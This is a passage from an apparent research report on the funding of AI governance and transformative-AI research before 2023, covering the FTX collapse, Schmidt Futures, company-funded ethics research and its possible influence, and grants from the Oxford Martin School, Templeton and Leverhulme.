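Researchers still waiting for their grants when FTX went bankrupt were unlikely to be paid, even if they had already hired staff or left a job. Those who had been paid might have to return the money, because US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company try to recover some of what it paid out before it failed. Payments made after about 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy, were especially at risk, and many recipients had to return them. Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving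 What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed in December 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. It is unclear how much governance researchers in particular lost or repaid.

The Legal Priorities Project was probably the governance group most exposed to FTX. The Future Fund had promised it $1.18 million, while Tallinn had given it $380,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund $135,000. The Future Fund accounts for 70% of the group's known grants from these three sources, and one of the Fund's two grants was meant to cover a year of salaries and running costs. The group had found several funders, as funders usually advise, but it still relied mainly on money from FTX.

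Researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund were affected too. Skoglund and Jona estimated that the collapse reduced expected donor spending on the long-term future by hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of this money had not yet been promised to anyone, but organisations had been making plans and setting salaries with it in mind. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standards. Applicants who had lost Future Fund money therefore found it harder to replace, and the remaining funders relied largely on money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

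## Schmidt Futures and company-funded policy research

The technology industry, another possible source of money, was richer than any donor described so far. Between 2016 and 2022 its largest companies spent tens of millions of dollars on AI ethics and policy, mostly for work on present harms. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, separately committed $125 million of family money to making AI beneficial. He could fund whatever seemed important, while the companies were paying for research that might affect how their own products were regulated.

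### AI2050

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched a fellowship programme called AI2050 in February 2022, with $125 million to spend over five years. That averages $25 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy awarded in 2022 for work that was plainly about governance. Eric Schmidt chaired the programme with James Manyika, an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures. They wanted to support ambitious research, often across several disciplines, that other funders tended to avoid. Fellows were to imagine that it was 2050 and AI had turned out very well, and then work on the problems people must have solved to get there.

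Manyika compiled a list of ten such problems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on each up to January 2023. Three are close to the concerns of people who study transformative AI: aligning AI systems' goals with human goals, dealing with geopolitical disruption, and governing the technology well. The other seven include making AI more capable, finding valuable uses for it, handling its economic effects and working out how people should live alongside it.

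The list was therefore broad enough to include much research on transformative AI. Under geopolitics, Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* gives examples that could have come from Dafoe's agenda, such as races to build AI at the expense of safety, verifiable treaties, and stable governance of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Its examples under alignment include catastrophic risks. But this wording dates from June 2023, when these subjects were much more prominent than at the launch, so it may overstate how much they mattered to Schmidt Futures in early 2022.

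AI2050's choice of fellows suggests that geopolitics and governance, two of its ten problems, together received less than the $5 million a year that an equal split would have given them. The first five fellows were Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist; Percy Liang, who studied the large "foundation models" behind many AI products; Daniela Rus, who was developing brain-inspired neural networks; Stuart Russell, who was looking for ways to make AI interpretable and provably safe; and John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Russell's project was technical safety research, and none of the other projects was clearly about governing transformative AI.

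In November Schmidt Futures (2022) named fifteen early-career fellows, who could receive up to $300,000 each over two years and up to $4 million in all. The only one with an obvious link to the groups in this report was Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who had earlier shared a grant with GovAI. Three others, John Zerilli, Karina Vold and Sina Fazelpour, were philosophers who worked on AI. Most of the rest were computer scientists or natural scientists.

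These figures give a rough upper limit on AI2050's funding for governance research through the end of 2022. If Zhang received the maximum and spent it all on transformative AI, the total would be $300,000. Adding the three philosophers on the same assumption raises it to $1.2 million, about 1% of the Schmidts' commitment. Tasioulas's award could add to this, but Schmidt Futures did not announce amounts for the first five fellows. The true figure is probably well below the limit, since philosophers of AI often study bias, explanation and responsibility in existing systems. A two-year fellowship also supports one scholar and perhaps a student or two, so it could not have sustained a research group.

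### Competitiveness, science and the White House

Much of Schmidt's other giving for AI was meant to help the United States compete or to speed up science. He chaired a national commission on AI from 2018 to 2021. In October 2021 the Schmidts set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen American competitiveness as AI changes national security, the economy and society. Two months later they established a programme at Yale on AI and national power.

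The Special Competitive Studies Project is as hard to classify as CSET. It considered very large changes from AI, but its purpose was to help one country outcompete its rivals, and researchers on transformative AI often worry that such rivalry will lead countries to neglect safety.

The biggest single sum went to science. In October 2022 Schmidt Futures announced a $148 million fellowship programme, larger than the whole AI2050 commitment, for young scientists who use AI in other fields. Universities would choose the fellows over six years. Schmidt's philanthropy took up AI safety more directly in February 2025, when Schmidt Sciences, which now runs AI2050, awarded $10 million for safety research.

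In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had also indirectly paid salaries at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. *Working the Refs*, a report by the industry watchdog Tech Transparency Project, says this covered at least two employees, hired through a fellowship scheme that brings in outside experts for short periods. One was Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff. In *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt already had great influence over American AI policy while investing heavily in AI companies.

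A second Politico story, in December 2022, reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the administration. Senator Chuck Grassley raised this in a letter to the General Services Administration. Some of the money went through the Day One Project of the Federation of American Scientists, which had more than twenty financial backers, so it is hard to trace any one salary to Schmidt. But according to the reporting that Grassley (2023) cites, White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

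None of this money paid for research, so it does not belong in a total for the field, but it is relevant to how independent a funder Schmidt could have been. A scholar who wanted to study whether governments should slow AI development would have had reason to wonder how Schmidt, who invested in AI and had close ties to the relevant officials, would react to the idea.

### The Partnership on AI

Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and work out best practices. Universities and nonprofits, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, joined as members. The table shows the partnership's income and spending in millions of dollars, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

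| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.5 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 44.2 |
| Spending | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 36.0 |

From 2019 the partnership spent about $8 million a year, roughly half of what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in an average year. It saved money in its first two years, then ran a deficit in each of the next four, using those savings to cover part of its spending.

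The tax filings do not separate company money from foundation money. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. If companies supplied the same share from 2017 to 2022, they gave about $23 million. This is only a rough estimate, because their share could have been quite different in the early years.

Some of the partnership's early directors cared a good deal about advanced AI, including Dario Amodei, who was on the board in 2017, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was the founding co-chair. But senior staff were mostly responsible for other subjects. The filings for 2020 to 2022 list heads of work on fairness, inclusion, and labour and the economy. A "head of AI safety" first appears in the filing for 2024. These filings name only the best-paid employees, so they could easily leave out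 a smaller project on safety or long-term policy.

A dispute over bail in California shows how the partnership handled disagreement between its members. In 2018 the state passed a bill to abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing someone before trial. The partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on implementing the bill. Researchers at one member, the MIT Media Lab, had concluded that courts should not use these algorithms at all. The draft instead set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly, such as checks for bias in the data.

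Rodrigo Ochigame, one of those researchers, described what followed in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). The researchers objected, and the partnership added that many experts thought no one should be detained because of a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession and urged the lab to leave. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, privately agreed that the partnership watered down the lab's views, but the lab stayed. The human rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved.

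The bail statement is hard to blame on commercial interest, because none of the big member companies sold such algorithms to courts. Ochigame thought this was why the concession came so easily. The episode is better evidence of the subtler problem that an organisation seeking agreement between companies and their critics will tend to recommend conditions on a technology's use, since the companies are unlikely to sign a call for a ban.

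### Policy and ethics staff inside companies

Companies also employed people to work on these questions. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January 2018 and set up an internal committee to apply its values to AI projects. Google published recommended practices that June and later advertised that it had produced more than 75 papers on "responsible AI" in 2019 and more than 200 in 2020. Google also announced a council of outside advisers in 2019 but cancelled it within weeks, after protests over one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

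Employees had less freedom than academics with company grants. In 2020 Reuters obtained internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing about certain topics, including the effects of AI. Google may not have applied these rules to every paper, but they could also have applied to outside academics who wrote papers with Google staff. Readers would have had no way to tell whether a paper had been subject to them.

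DeepMind and OpenAI were more likely to fund research on transformative AI, because both were trying to build artificial general intelligence. Both employed policy researchers, and DeepMind hired Dafoe, one of the field's leaders, from GovAI in 2021. Companies seldom publish what such teams cost. At $300,000 a year per researcher, the rate Farquhar used for technical staff before 2018, a team of ten would have cost roughly $3 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $2.5 million to GovAI.

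### Gifts to universities

In January 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019), Joaquin Quiñonero Candela called this an initial grant. He was a Facebook director of machine learning and sat on the Partnership on AI's board. The university's *Facebook supports research at TUM* gives the sum as €6.5 million.

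Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist who led the institute, explained the terms in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). The institute had written assurances that it could spend the money on any research, and no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would fund doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts instead of permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook to get another grant. Temporary contracts could also make researchers more reluctant to displease Facebook, because they would need another job soon and might well be considering Facebook as an employer.

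The Bavarian government told the state parliament that Facebook had attached no conditions. But the science ministry did not have a copy of the contract and was relying on what the university had told it, so the government's assurance added little to Lütge's.

Amazon's joint programme with the US National Science Foundation, also from 2019, had stronger safeguards. Amazon and the foundation each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. According to the foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), the first call offered about $7.6 million for six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. Amazon had no part in choosing the projects. The foundation announced that a later group of winners, in 2022, could receive up to $9.5 million in all.

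The programme could suit Amazon without giving it a vote on individual proposals, because the rules of the call favoured some kinds of research over others. Every project needed a leader with expertise in computer science and had to show "computational innovation". Topics included algorithms that adjust to different groups of people and statistical methods for detecting bias. The programme's declared purpose was to increase public acceptance of AI systems so that the country could benefit from them. A lawyer who wanted to study whether some systems should be banned could have joined a team but would have struggled to lead one.

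The table compares the three main commitments from companies to outside organisations.

| Recipient | Company money | Main subject | Who chose the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2017–2022 | Perhaps $23m | Good practice for AI in use | Its staff and board, which included company employees |
| Technical University of Munich, from 2019 | $7.5m | Ethics of AI | The institute |
| Fairness programme with the National Science Foundation, from 2019 | Up to $10m | Technical work on fairness | The foundation |

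Public records can omit company money even when a government agency runs the programme. The National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the award figures on the foundation's website exclude Amazon's share. Someone adding up those figures would underestimate the programme's size and think it was entirely publicly funded.

Companies also helped start independent institutes. Microsoft provided the first funding for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of the costs of New York University's AI Now Institute, which later became a prominent critic of the industry. People who had made fortunes in technology also funded the field personally. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, helped pay for the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

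### How common company funding was

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how many academics had taken money from large technology companies. They listed every tenure-track research professor in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI. They also looked for other ties, such as doctoral fellowships, internships or consulting jobs. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

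Many professors did not publish enough about their funding to be classified, so the table gives each result as a share of the professors who could be classified and as a share of all professors.

| Professors | Number | Direct funding, known cases | Direct funding, everyone | Any tie, known cases | Any tie, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
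| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The best-known results are that 58% of ethics researchers had received company grants and 97% had some financial tie. Both figures leave out the 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unknown. If none of them had received a grant, the 58% would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%.

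The 97% is probably too high, because a single internship on a CV establishes a tie, while ruling one out takes a complete record of someone's grants, studies and jobs. People with ties are therefore overrepresented among the known cases. Even so, at least 65% of the ethics researchers had a tie. Mohamed Abdalla, one of the paper's two authors, had been an intern at Google.

Among both ethics researchers and other AI researchers, 58% had received direct funding. Companies may have been supporting AI research in general, with ethics as a small part of it. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they expected such general support to complicate the comparison. The equal shares weaken any suggestion that companies singled out ethicists. The conflict of interest can still do harm, because a grant for image recognition can make someone reluctant to criticise the company that paid for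 it.

Company ties were also common at conferences and in journals. The study covered three meetings of the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Google sponsored all three, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two. Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 opinion articles on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, and ten had at least one author with past or present financial ties to a large technology company.

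The study is less useful for judging governance research because it covered only computer scientists, while most governance researchers worked in politics, law or philosophy, or at think tanks. It shows how many scholars were in a position to be influenced, but not how far the money changed their work, since it did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars.

Two newer studies have larger samples, but they too cover AI research in general, little of which concerns policy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers became more common and more influential over time, and they cited one another more than other papers did. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in a third of peer-reviewed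 papers on language processing, but took no position on whether this did harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example closer to governance. Seventeen researchers had published a proposal for basing AI policy on scientific evidence, and the proposal did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI companies. Regulation could have affected their businesses, so policymakers might have read the proposal differently had they known about these ties. This is one article from after the period, and it does not show how often such ties went undisclosed.

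### Whether the money steered work away from regulation

Ochigame made the most serious charge, that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. In 2018 the public learned that Facebook had let a political marketing firm obtain data on some 50 million users, that Google was working on image recognition for military drones, and that Amazon was selling facial recognition to the police. Thousands of technology workers protested. In the same months, the companies published ethical principles, released tools for detecting bias and began funding academic centres.

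According to Ochigame, the companies were happy with voluntary principles and could accept laws that required technical adjustments, which large firms could afford more easily than small ones. They opposed laws that would restrict or ban a profitable technology. Research on making algorithms fairer helped them because it implied that the problem was a product flaw that engineers could fix. When San Francisco and several other cities banned official use of facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

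Some testimony from insiders supports this. Ochigame was present in January 2019 when Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both maintained that they had started with better intentions. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped found the study of algorithmic fairness while at Microsoft, told Ochigame that managers had encouraged the work because they wanted to avoid regulatory problems with a new advertising system. Dwork already had a personal interest in discriminatory advertising, and Microsoft gave her the means to pursue an idea that was also commercially useful.

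Ochigame also claimed that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda, but gave no count of projects or papers to support this. Ochigame took part in the disputes and had volunteered for a group that opposes prisons. The testimony is still valuable because it rests partly on emails and meetings that outsiders could not have seen.

Some academics defended company funding. Lütge accepted that companies sometimes pay for academic guidance to help them avoid regulation, but argued that Facebook had said it was willing to accept government oversight. He did not object to a company improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, thought industry could legitimately fund ethics research as long as nobody treated the money as excusing a company's conduct. AI Now took company money and still criticised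 the companies, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that such funding prevents criticism.

Access to data gave researchers another reason to cooperate with companies. Companies keep their systems secret, and Abdalla and Abdalla conceded that critical research was almost impossible without company permission. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), this sets the field apart from most other science on global problems, because the companies that regulation might affect also control the evidence. Refusing company grants would not have given outside researchers access, and might have left them knowing even less.

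Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which claimed by 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking, and industry lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The comparison shows that a funder can influence a field without asking anyone to falsify a result. It is limited because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to reveal their intentions, and nothing similar had happened to technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore did not claim that the influence was deliberate, but they expected researchers who needed grants to drift towards questions that companies liked even if nobody intended it.

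When Google was the target of critical research, it accepted that funding can be a reason to doubt a study. In 2017 it dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog, because Oracle, a rival, had helped pay for it.

The evidence supports the milder claim that company money favoured some questions over others. The Amazon programme's rules show this directly, and Dwork's account suggests why a company would want to favour some questions. There is much less evidence that companies changed the conclusions of researchers they funded, and none of these studies tested whether they did.

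### How much reached transformative AI governance

The company gifts with a known purpose went almost entirely to work on present harms. The Munich institute, the Amazon programme and most of the Partnership on AI's work dealt with systems already in use or close to it. A tenth of the three commitments in the table would have been about $4 million over several years, roughly what GovAI received from its main funders up to July 2022. Nothing in the published terms suggests that as much as a tenth supported research on transformative AI.

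Companies had practical reasons for this choice. A biased advertising system or a facial recognition scandal could drive away customers and lead to new laws within a year or two. The dangers of transformative AI were further away and would fall mostly on other people, as Dafoe had pointed out. Researchers studying them could also conclude that companies should build their most valuable products more slowly.

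GovAI refused company grants once it was independent, so company money reached the field mainly through salaries. These could have been substantial. If DeepMind and OpenAI together had employed 20 people on the governance of advanced AI in 2022, they would have spent $6 million at Farquhar's rate, more than half of what Open Philanthropy awarded for plainly governance work. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but even a much smaller team would have cost more than Tallinn's fund gave to all its governance groups that year. University groups and think tanks could not have applied for this money, and the researchers who earned it needed their employer's permission to publish.

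## Conventional funders that backed early research centres

Three established funders paid for research centres that studied transformative AI before 2023: the Oxford Martin School, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. They committed about $23 million, nearly two-thirds of it from Leverhulme. Perhaps a sixth to a third of the total was for work on catastrophic risk from AI. All three funded centres with broader subjects, and none of the grants came from a single-discipline panel. The applicants either were eminent or had personally convinced the donor.

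### The Oxford Martin School

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift the university had ever received, for a school to study the main problems of the 21st century. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that Nick Bostrom heard about the plan through another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Oxford also seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner.

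Martin's endowment was to provide £3 million a year, according to the Institute for the Future. The school would have a small permanent hub and a changing set of research institutes around it. The Future of Humanity Institute was one of the first institutes, initially for three years. It was meant to look for long-term issues that spanned the other institutes' subjects.

According to Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the school paid £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, through a first grant and several extensions, and then £1.2 million from 2012 to 2014 for a programme on the "potential social impacts of future transformative technologies".

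Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its existence, found its founding surprising. Academic funders prefer subjects that have prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and the institute's subject had none of these. Martin's enthusiasm made up for that. He promoted the institute when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

However, Martin was not paying specifically for research on AI. In its first years, the institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. AI became a main topic only around 2011, after a chapter Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The school had funded a few people to think about the long-term future, and several years later they concluded that AI was one of the most important parts of it.

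### Templeton's grants to Cambridge

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a charity founded by the investor John Templeton, mostly supports research on subjects such as religion and human flourishing. In 2015 it gave $2.74 million to CSER, Cambridge's existential risk centre, for a three-year project under Huw Price. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", so the project did not have to fit the foundation's usual subjects.

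Price's project covered all technologies that might threaten human survival, with AI and biotechnology as examples. It raised the possibility that AI could put the power to do catastrophic harm beyond human control. But the plan was to develop a general method for identifying and managing such risks, and to publish scientific papers and practical guidance.

A second three-year grant, for $1.61 million, began in December 2019 under Martin Rees. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes the first project as a successful pilot. AI was less prominent in the second project. The summary mentions malicious use of AI, alongside pandemics and biodiversity loss, but not the danger of people losing control of it.

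The foundation's other AI grants had little to do with governance. It gave Jesus College, Cambridge, $195,421 for conferences on AI, the humanities and religion, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*. The foundation's *Global AI Narratives* describes another Cambridge project, which collected stories about AI from parts of the world that Western research tends to overlook. Sandberg's account of the income of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute mentions no Templeton money. The foundation did give Oxford about $250,000 for *AI and Human Flourishing*, a project on how advanced AI could support human development, but not until 2023.

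### The Leverhulme centre

Leverhulme made by far the largest of these grants. In December 2014 the trust announced a competition for research centres, with up to £10 million over ten years for each. In its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the trust asked for bold, "disruptive" research on a subject important to society, preferably combining several disciplines, and mentioned its reputation for supporting "somewhat higher risk" work. Each British university could submit one bid.

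Applicants could choose any subject. When the competition ran again, they had to show that they would not duplicate work already under way on a similar scale (Smith, 2017, *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding*). Rules like these help applicants whose subject has not been funded before, but they would make it harder for a second AI centre to win, because the first already existed.

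Cambridge's bid came from CSER and the university's humanities research centre, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Price led it with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning. The partners were Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In December 2015 the bid won the full £10 million, then about $15 million, to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

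The new centre would study the opportunities and challenges of AI in both the short and long term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, who had helped develop the proposal, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that the safe long-term development of AI would be at the centre's core. But its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, and would include nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

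He expected the grant to pay for about ten postdocs across the four universities, and thought its length was one of its main benefits. With ten years of funding, good researchers could expect to make a career in the subject. The Future of Life Institute's grants lasted three years at most, and even Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET lasted five.

The Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced three other winners in the first round, for forensic science, the design of new materials and ways of limiting climate change. All three built on established fields, but the trust described Cambridge's task as developing a new one.

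### How much went to catastrophic AI risk

None of the three funders published a breakdown by subject, so any estimate must rely on publications and project descriptions. The table includes technical safety research as well as governance.

| Funder | Total | Share for catastrophic AI risk | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £2.5m | 25–45% | £0.6m–£1.1m |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation, two CSER grants | $4.4m | 0–20% | Up to $0.9m |
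| Leverhulme Trust | £10m | 20–33% | £2.0m–£3.3m |

The Oxford estimate assumes that a tenth of the school's money went to AI risk before 2011, and between a third and two-thirds from 2011 on. The second programme also paid for other work, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Counting publications gives a lower figure, since only three of the 17 different works listed in Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* are mainly about AI. But one of the three is *Superintelligence*, which took Bostrom about five years and influenced the field far more than most of the others.

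Publications from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) suggest that little of Templeton's money went to AI. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* lists 29 papers, videos and other outputs from the first grant. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about catastrophic risk from AI. Several are about conservation or how to combine experts' judgments, and one is about preventing supervolcanic eruptions.

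The list probably understates the AI work that the grant made possible. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* names six main publications from CSER, one of which is about AI. This is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report written with the Future of Humanity Institute and others on how criminals and hostile states might use AI and what could be done about it. Cambridge says the report encouraged OpenAI to delay publishing some results in 2019, but the university wrote this account for a national assessment of research, so it had good reason to emphasise CSER's influence. The upper figure of 20% is based on this one publication in six, though Templeton may not have paid for the report.

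The Leverhulme figure is the least certain. Farquhar's $500,000 forecast for the centre's value alignment and policy project in 2017 is a third of the centre's average annual budget. Some of that project probably concerned AI already in use, so a third is a reasonable upper estimate, though researchers on the centre's other projects may also have worked on catastrophic risk.

Together the estimates come to between $4 million and $7.5 million, and several years of Leverhulme's money remained to be spent after 2022. The higher figure is about half of what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in an average year. The total for governance alone would be lower, because the Future of Humanity Institute hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 but did not start its governance programme until 2017, after the school's funding had ended.

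A broad grant can also support work that its title doesn't mention. From 2006 to 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute took part in an EU-funded project on human enhancement. Sandberg recalled that the staff tried to deliver what they had promised while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most. The Templeton and Leverhulme grants may have given researchers similar freedom, but a list of publications would not show it.

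### What the successful proposals had in common

The proposals were all broad enough that a trustee who doubted superintelligence was possible could still see value in any of them. Price and Rees presented AI as one of several dangers, the Leverhulme applicants gave AI's benefits as much attention as its risks, and Bostrom's institute covered almost anything that might affect humanity's future.

Earlier in 2015, some of the same people had described their work more narrowly to a different funder. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh won Musk's money for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *1 million grant for research into long term impact* quotes their promise to "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", including systems that surpass people at most tasks. They may have adapted each proposal to its funder, or Price and the other partners may have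 had wider interests. Nobody knows whether Leverhulme would have rejected the narrower version.

This breadth had drawbacks. Sandberg described the institute's early years as short of money, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The researchers sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Academics from other parts of Oxford sat on the institute's appointment panels, so it also had to hire people whose work those academics would recognise. Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million to study whether insurers' reliance on the same risk models could cause them to fail together. Sandberg thought the research was useful but not a natural fit.

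The Cambridge applicants also had a standing that few in the field could match. Price held a named chair in philosophy, Rees was Astronomer Royal, and Russell was one of the world's best-known AI researchers. Their reputations reassured trustees who could not easily judge the subject. Bostrom was much less established in 2005, but he had a living donor who already shared his concerns. Even with a good proposal, a researcher with neither advantage would have found it much harder to get this kind of funding.

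The sums were also small enough that the funders could have carried on much as before if the research had produced nothing of value. The £1.3 million that the Future of Humanity Institute received by 2012 was less than 2% of Martin's gift. The AI centre's grant equalled about 9% of the £110 million that Leverhulme awarded in 2015, and the trust would pay it over ten years.

Some conventional money came as matching funds, which added to what a group raised from other donors but were unavailable to groups without any. In 2009 Martin offered $50 million to match new gifts to his school, and Oxford Martin School's *Challenge success* reports that 30 donors had their gifts matched. The Isaac Newton Trust, a smaller source of this kind, supported CSER. Its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries, and says that most of the grants agreed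 at that meeting required matching funds.

### What happened when the grants ended

The Oxford Martin School and Templeton both renewed their support at least once. The school extended its first grant several times and then funded the second programme. Its own pages give different end dates for this support. One gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The 2012 date probably refers to the original grant and the 2015 date to the programme on future technology, though Sandberg says that programme's funding ended in 2014.

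Private donors then took over the funding. The Future of Humanity Institute had only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves before a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, which Sandberg puts at £1.6 million. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised up to £13.3 million more, over five times what the school had paid in nine years. The institute never spent a large part of it, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring.

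Templeton's second grant to CSER was 41% smaller than the first and began 14 months after the first had ended. CSER would have struggled to survive the gap without other income. The second grant ended in November 2022, and it is unclear whether CSER asked for a third. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute's support allowed CSER to fund a five-year post for its next director, who started in July 2023. CSER could not have recruited a director without that support.

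Leverhulme's ten-year grant started in 2016, so it did not come up for renewal before 2023. The trust continued to hold open competitions for new centres. By the end of 2022, it was the only one of the three funders still paying for a centre that worked on AI's long-term effects.

### The rejections nobody sees

These grants show that conventional funders could support research on transformative AI, and Leverhulme gave more money, and for longer, than most private donors in the field. An applicant's chance of success can't be estimated from these grants alone, because no one has published a list of rejected proposals.

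Many such proposals would never have reached a funder. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by someone in another university's research office, describes how that university chose its single bid for the first Leverhulme competition. Academics put forward ten proposals, and a panel from several faculties found it hard to choose between such different subjects. It picked one, and Leverhulme never saw the other nine. If 50 universities (an invented figure) had each done the same, 500 ideas would have produced 50 bids and four centres, a success rate of under 1%. A university could reject an AI governance centre in this way without leaving any public record.

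Conventional funders may have given so little because few researchers applied or because most applications failed, and the public evidence fits both explanations. If, for example, researchers made only three serious attempts to get a large grant for work on AI's long-term risks and all three succeeded, the main problem was that too few people applied. If they made 60 attempts and three succeeded, the main problem was reluctant funders or weak proposals.

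Without the rejected bids for comparison, it is also hard to tell which features of the winning bids mattered. The winning bids were all broad, but the losing ones may have been just as broad, since funders often ask for work that crosses disciplines. Some losing bids may also have come from eminent applicants.

The three cases were also not independent. Price led both the Leverhulme bid and the first Templeton project, and Bostrom was a partner in the Leverhulme centre. Leverhulme and Templeton made their first grants within about a year of *Superintelligence* and Musk's $10 million gift, when AI risk was unusually prominent, and both chose Cambridge. Their decisions are therefore little evidence of how they would have treated a less famous university, or the same applicants a few years earlier.

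## Why government research councils funded so little of it

Before 2023, government research councils paid for a lot of work on making AI fairer, more trustworthy and easier to explain, but very little on governing transformative AI. The clearest exception is a €2 million European grant to Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and perhaps a third of that went to work on AI. Reviewers tend to mark down unusual and interdisciplinary proposals, but the penalties researchers have measured are too small to explain the gap. It probably mattered more that funders did not request this research in the big public programmes and that few people applied to do it.

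### What the councils did pay for

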